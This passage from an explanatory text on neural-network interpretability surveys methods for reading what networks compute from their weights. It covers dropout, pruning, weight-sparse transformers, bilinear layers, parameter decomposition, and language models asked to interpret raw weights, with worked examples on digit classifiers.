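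A short calculation supports this. Suppose that hidden unit j adds c_j to a linear output, where c_j is its activation times its outgoing weight. Averaged over all the random removals,

squared error with dropout = squared error without dropout + Σ_j c_j²

With dropout, if an output needs a total of 3, two units that contribute 100 and −97 raise the error by 19,409. A single unit contributing 3 raises it by 9, and two units contributing 1.5 each raise it by 4.5. Dropout therefore discourages units that cancel each other, which should include units that add noise other units have to remove. But it also encourages duplicate units, which make removing a single unit a poor test of what that unit does.

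The 2014 comparison used networks that draw digits, and such networks tend to develop local strokes anyway. It is weaker evidence about digit classifiers.

### Networks with few connections

Pruning removes weights outright. Mozer and Smolensky's skeletonization removed whole hidden units, but pruning can also remove individual connections, often well over 95 per cent of them, without much loss of accuracy. In the textbook's digit network, keeping 5 per cent would leave about 1,190 weights, or 40 per hidden unit.

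One group of researchers pruned an MNIST classifier in this way and then drew its entire computation. They showed the first layer, which contains most of the weights, as a set of weight images. The drawing showed that the score for the digit 2 was −2.39 for every image, so the network answered "2" whenever the other nine scores were all below −2.39. This is a sensible saving, since one digit can serve as a fixed reference for the others. The drawing also showed that ink in the top few rows counted heavily against a 7.

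The pruned network gives 2 a constant score, which would be very hard to discover from weight images alone. The original network may well have had active evidence for 2s, which pruning removed because the network could work without it. The drawing therefore explains the original only to the extent that the two networks agree.

Researchers have since trained language models with most of their weights held at zero from the start. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the remaining weights have individual meanings. Their method sets each of these weights to zero in turn and finds where in a text the model's predictions change most. A second language model reads those passages and writes 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs, such as "the current word is a number from this list". The best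 candidate must then pass two checks.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it only where the description applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the description recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase to 0.009, the remaining places account for 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of the text doesn't count.

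The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the strictest test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each description on ten further pieces of text and required a reliably high average:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, about 99% zeros | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Short stories, about 98% zeros | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
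| Short stories, no forced zeros | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, no forced zeros | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fall from 12.0 to 0.4 per cent for Pythia shows how easily a description can fit a weight by chance. The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent is good evidence that sparsity helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

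Even so, most nonzero weights failed, and passing means only that somebody can predict when a weight matters, not that they can explain what it contributes. Sparse training also weakens the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the code model retains "some language modeling capability". Applying the test to a digit classifier would require a language for describing images as precise as "this word is on the list", which is harder to supply than the test itself.

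### Hidden units that multiply

In an ordinary hidden layer, the function f makes it hard to trace how pixels combine. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that have no f. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

h = (w·x) × (v·x)

Multiplying this out gives one term, w_i v_j x_i x_j, for each pair of pixels. A digit's score adds up the hidden activations times their outgoing weights, so it is also a sum over pairs:

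score = xᵀBx = Σ_ij B_ij x_i x_j

B is a table with one row and one column per pixel. Only the total of B_ij and B_ji matters, because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, so one can make the two entries equal. For 784 pixels this still leaves 307,720 separate numbers per digit. But a table that is symmetric in this way always has a set of eigenvectors, e_1, e_2 and so on, each of length 1 and all at right angles, for which

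xᵀBx = Σ_i μ_i (e_i·x)²

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so a person can draw it as an image. Its eigenvalue μ_i determines whether the eigenvector raises or lowers the score, and how strongly.

Here is an example with two pixels and one hidden unit. The unit's two sums are 2x1 + x2 and x1 + 2x2, and its outgoing weight is 1. Their product is 2x1² + 5x1x2 + 2x2², so the rows of B are (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2). The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 4.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of −0.5. The score is therefore 2.25(x1 + x2)² − 0.25(x1 − x2)²:

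| Input (x1, x2) | From (1, 1)/√2 | From (1, −1)/√2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The unit's weights form two images with uneven pixel weights, while the main eigenvector weights two pixels equally. Dropping the other eigenvector changes the scores only slightly, from 2 to 2.25.

Because of the squaring, an eigenvector and its negative are equivalent. An image can activate an eigenvector by matching its positive areas or its negative areas, but the two cancel out if it matches both. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 in both sums computes (x1 − x2)², which is XOR.

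Eigenvectors also avoid much of the ambiguity of ordinary hidden weights. If two bilinear networks without biases give the same scores for every input, they have the same symmetric B, even if their hidden units differ. Swapping the units, or rescaling them in a way that preserves the scores, therefore doesn't change the pictures. Some ambiguity remains because adding the same table to B for all ten digits doesn't change the network's answers, just as with the ten templates of a single-layer network, and because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues have no fixed directions.

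Pearce and colleagues trained such a network on MNIST, with an extra linear layer before the bilinear one, and used the linear layer's weights to turn the eigenvectors back into pixel images. Only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were large. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors showed the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two showed the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret. One showed an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

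The top eigenvectors were also similar between networks trained from different random starts, with an average cosine between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. They also explained individual answers, such as why the network correctly classified one badly drawn 5. The positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, but the negative ones counted least against 5.

Pearce and colleagues tested the pictures by using them to make the network misclassify images. From the eigenvectors alone, without running the network, they computed a faint pattern that should make it classify digits as 3s. Adding the pattern to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pixels in a random order. The pictures also revealed a weakness in a network trained without added noise. Its eigenvectors had large values at the edge of the image, and a pattern confined to those rarely used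 pixels caused errors.

Adding random noise to the training images did the most to make the pictures clearer, while weight decay mainly reduced the number of important eigenvectors without changing how they looked. Dropout made little difference even when it removed more than half of the units, so the improvement that Srivastava and colleagues saw doesn't occur in every kind of network.

Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a problem whose answer they already knew. In a public puzzle from 2023, people had to work out the rule behind a network's yes-or-no answers to MNIST images. The rule was to answer yes if the image resembled one particular 1 or that 1's negative. A bilinear network trained on the same rule had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the 1. However, the rule suits this architecture especially well, because squaring gives the same result for an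 image and its negative, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network.

They don't report how replacing an ordinary hidden layer with a bilinear one affects accuracy on MNIST. In small language models, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337 after the same amount of data, compared with 1.321 for the best alternative, and the gap nearly vanished when the models trained for the same time. They also converted an existing language model with 1.1 billion weights by gradually removing its nonlinear function during further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05. Converting a model keeps the replacement closer to the original than training a new one does, but somebody would still have to check that the two work in the same way.

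A single bilinear layer can compute only quadratic functions of the pixels, however many hidden units it has. The eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, even though the useful parts of a digit need not be.

### Splitting up a trained network

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished network and leaves it unchanged. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a description of a network one hidden unit at a time is perfectly accurate, but longer than necessary and full of units with several roles. They look for other parts that add up to the same weights:

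W = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

One method splits a network's weights into parts. Each part is a complete set of weights for the network, most of them usually zero or small. Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each is simple, meaning it has low rank. A table of weights has rank 1 if it responds to a single pattern of inputs and passes the result on in a single pattern of outputs.

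The method uses the slope of the output to estimate how important each part is for a given input, the same shortcut Mozer and Smolensky used for hidden units. It then runs the network with only the k most important parts and adjusts those parts to bring the output closer to the original.

The pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two hidden dimensions, shows what the method should find. The natural parts are five tables that each keep one feature's column of W and set the others to zero. When only feature 1 is on, its part alone gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 for output 1. The other outputs receive only their bias of −0.447, which ReLU turns into 0, so one part out of five reproduces the whole answer. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the network wrongly outputs 0.45 for feature 2. The parts for features 1 and 3 together output only zeros. Reproducing the mistake also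 takes the part for feature 2, which is off, so explaining a network's errors can take more parts than explaining its correct answers.

The method found these five parts almost exactly. The cosine between each true column and the nearest learned one averaged 0.998, an angle of about 4 degrees, but the learned columns were about 11 per cent too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the cosine was 0.996 and the columns were 6 or 7 per cent too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features causes the shrinkage. Standard ways of splitting a table of weights couldn't have found all five parts, since they find at most two in a table with two rows.

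A harder test used a network with 50 ReLU units that approximates 100 separate functions, one per input. Each function involves several hidden units, and each unit helps compute several functions, so labels for single units would explain little. The method recovered a part for each function. For a given input, removing half of the irrelevant parts barely changed the output, but removing the relevant part as well caused large errors. Some parts also contributed slightly to a second function, and this was more common when the 50 units were spread over two layers.

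The original method needs a lot of memory, because every part is as large as the network, and it works only if someone chooses k well. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses rank-1 parts instead. A small helper network predicts how much each part matters for an input, as a number g from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between its g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. It also pushes every g towards 0, so a part keeps a high g only if the network needs it on that input.

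Weakening the parts by different random amounts is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded ones at once. If two unneeded parts contributed 5 and −5, removing both would not change the output, but weakening only one would. The version with random weakening recovered the known answers in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the original method had failed.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replace the random amounts with the ones that do the most damage, and apply the method to a language model with 67 million weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce computation by decomposing only what the network uses on chosen inputs. When they chose three of the inputs in the network with 100 functions, they recovered exactly the three matching parts in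 about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

They also used the parts to edit a language model. After they swapped the output patterns of two pairs of parts, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", the reverse of normal Python usage. Its other predictions barely changed. The parts weren't trained to support such a swap, so this is good evidence that they correspond to something in the original network.

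Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when the same language model was fully decomposed twice, from different random starts, the best-matching parts had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5. This is a reason for caution, because a method that explains the original network should find nearly the same parts each time. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a network does a task in two redundant ways, the decomposition may keep only one of them.

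For digits, the main doubt is whether a small classifier has separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If a digit network with 30 hidden units uses nearly all of its weights on nearly every image, the method can leave out little. A rank-1 part would at least be easy to draw, with one picture showing the pixels it responds to and a row of squares showing the hidden units it affects.

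### Asking a language model to read the weights

All of these methods still need someone to interpret the result. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can identify what a small network was trained to do from its raw weights. In one experiment, it read 17,253 weights as text, without tools, and identified the game that the network played. This approach leaves the network unchanged, so a correct reading would explain the original network.

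Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models do use the weights. But the inputs were a 10-by-10 grid with a separate labeled channel for each kind of object, such as the player or obstacles. Inputs that were never active kept their small starting weights, so the sizes of the weights nearly form a map of where each kind of object appeared. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew that map with three lines of code, and most of the games are easy to recognize from it.

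Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network for the same game had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly missed the rules, describing the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player hits them by choosing the action "do nothing". Its description of a game about a falling asteroid was nearly correct, but it called the game Frogger in all three attempts.

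Familiarity with common datasets is a bigger problem with images. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. With about 90 per cent confidence, the model correctly identified two networks as trained on CIFAR-10, and it correctly found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one network, which moved the vehicle classes without affecting accuracy. The model found the vehicle group at its new positions but named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so all nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a network trained on Japanese characters for one trained on MNIST, and it labeled the output for trees "frog" in a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy.

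Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, on one model, and 125,000 weights may be too many for any reader to follow by hand. Still, reordering the outputs is an easy check that would also be useful with human readers, because someone who knows that a network classifies digits will tend to see strokes and loops in its weight images.

Conversely, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units, without seeing any images. Astra made the first layer detect strokes, bars, regions and the insides of loops, and used the second to match these features against several versions of each digit. The result was close to the textbook's imagined network of part detectors, and every unit had a known purpose. Accuracy averaged 49.6 per cent over three attempts, compared with 82.0 per cent for matching each image to the average image of each digit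 and 96.7 per cent for a trained network of the same shape.
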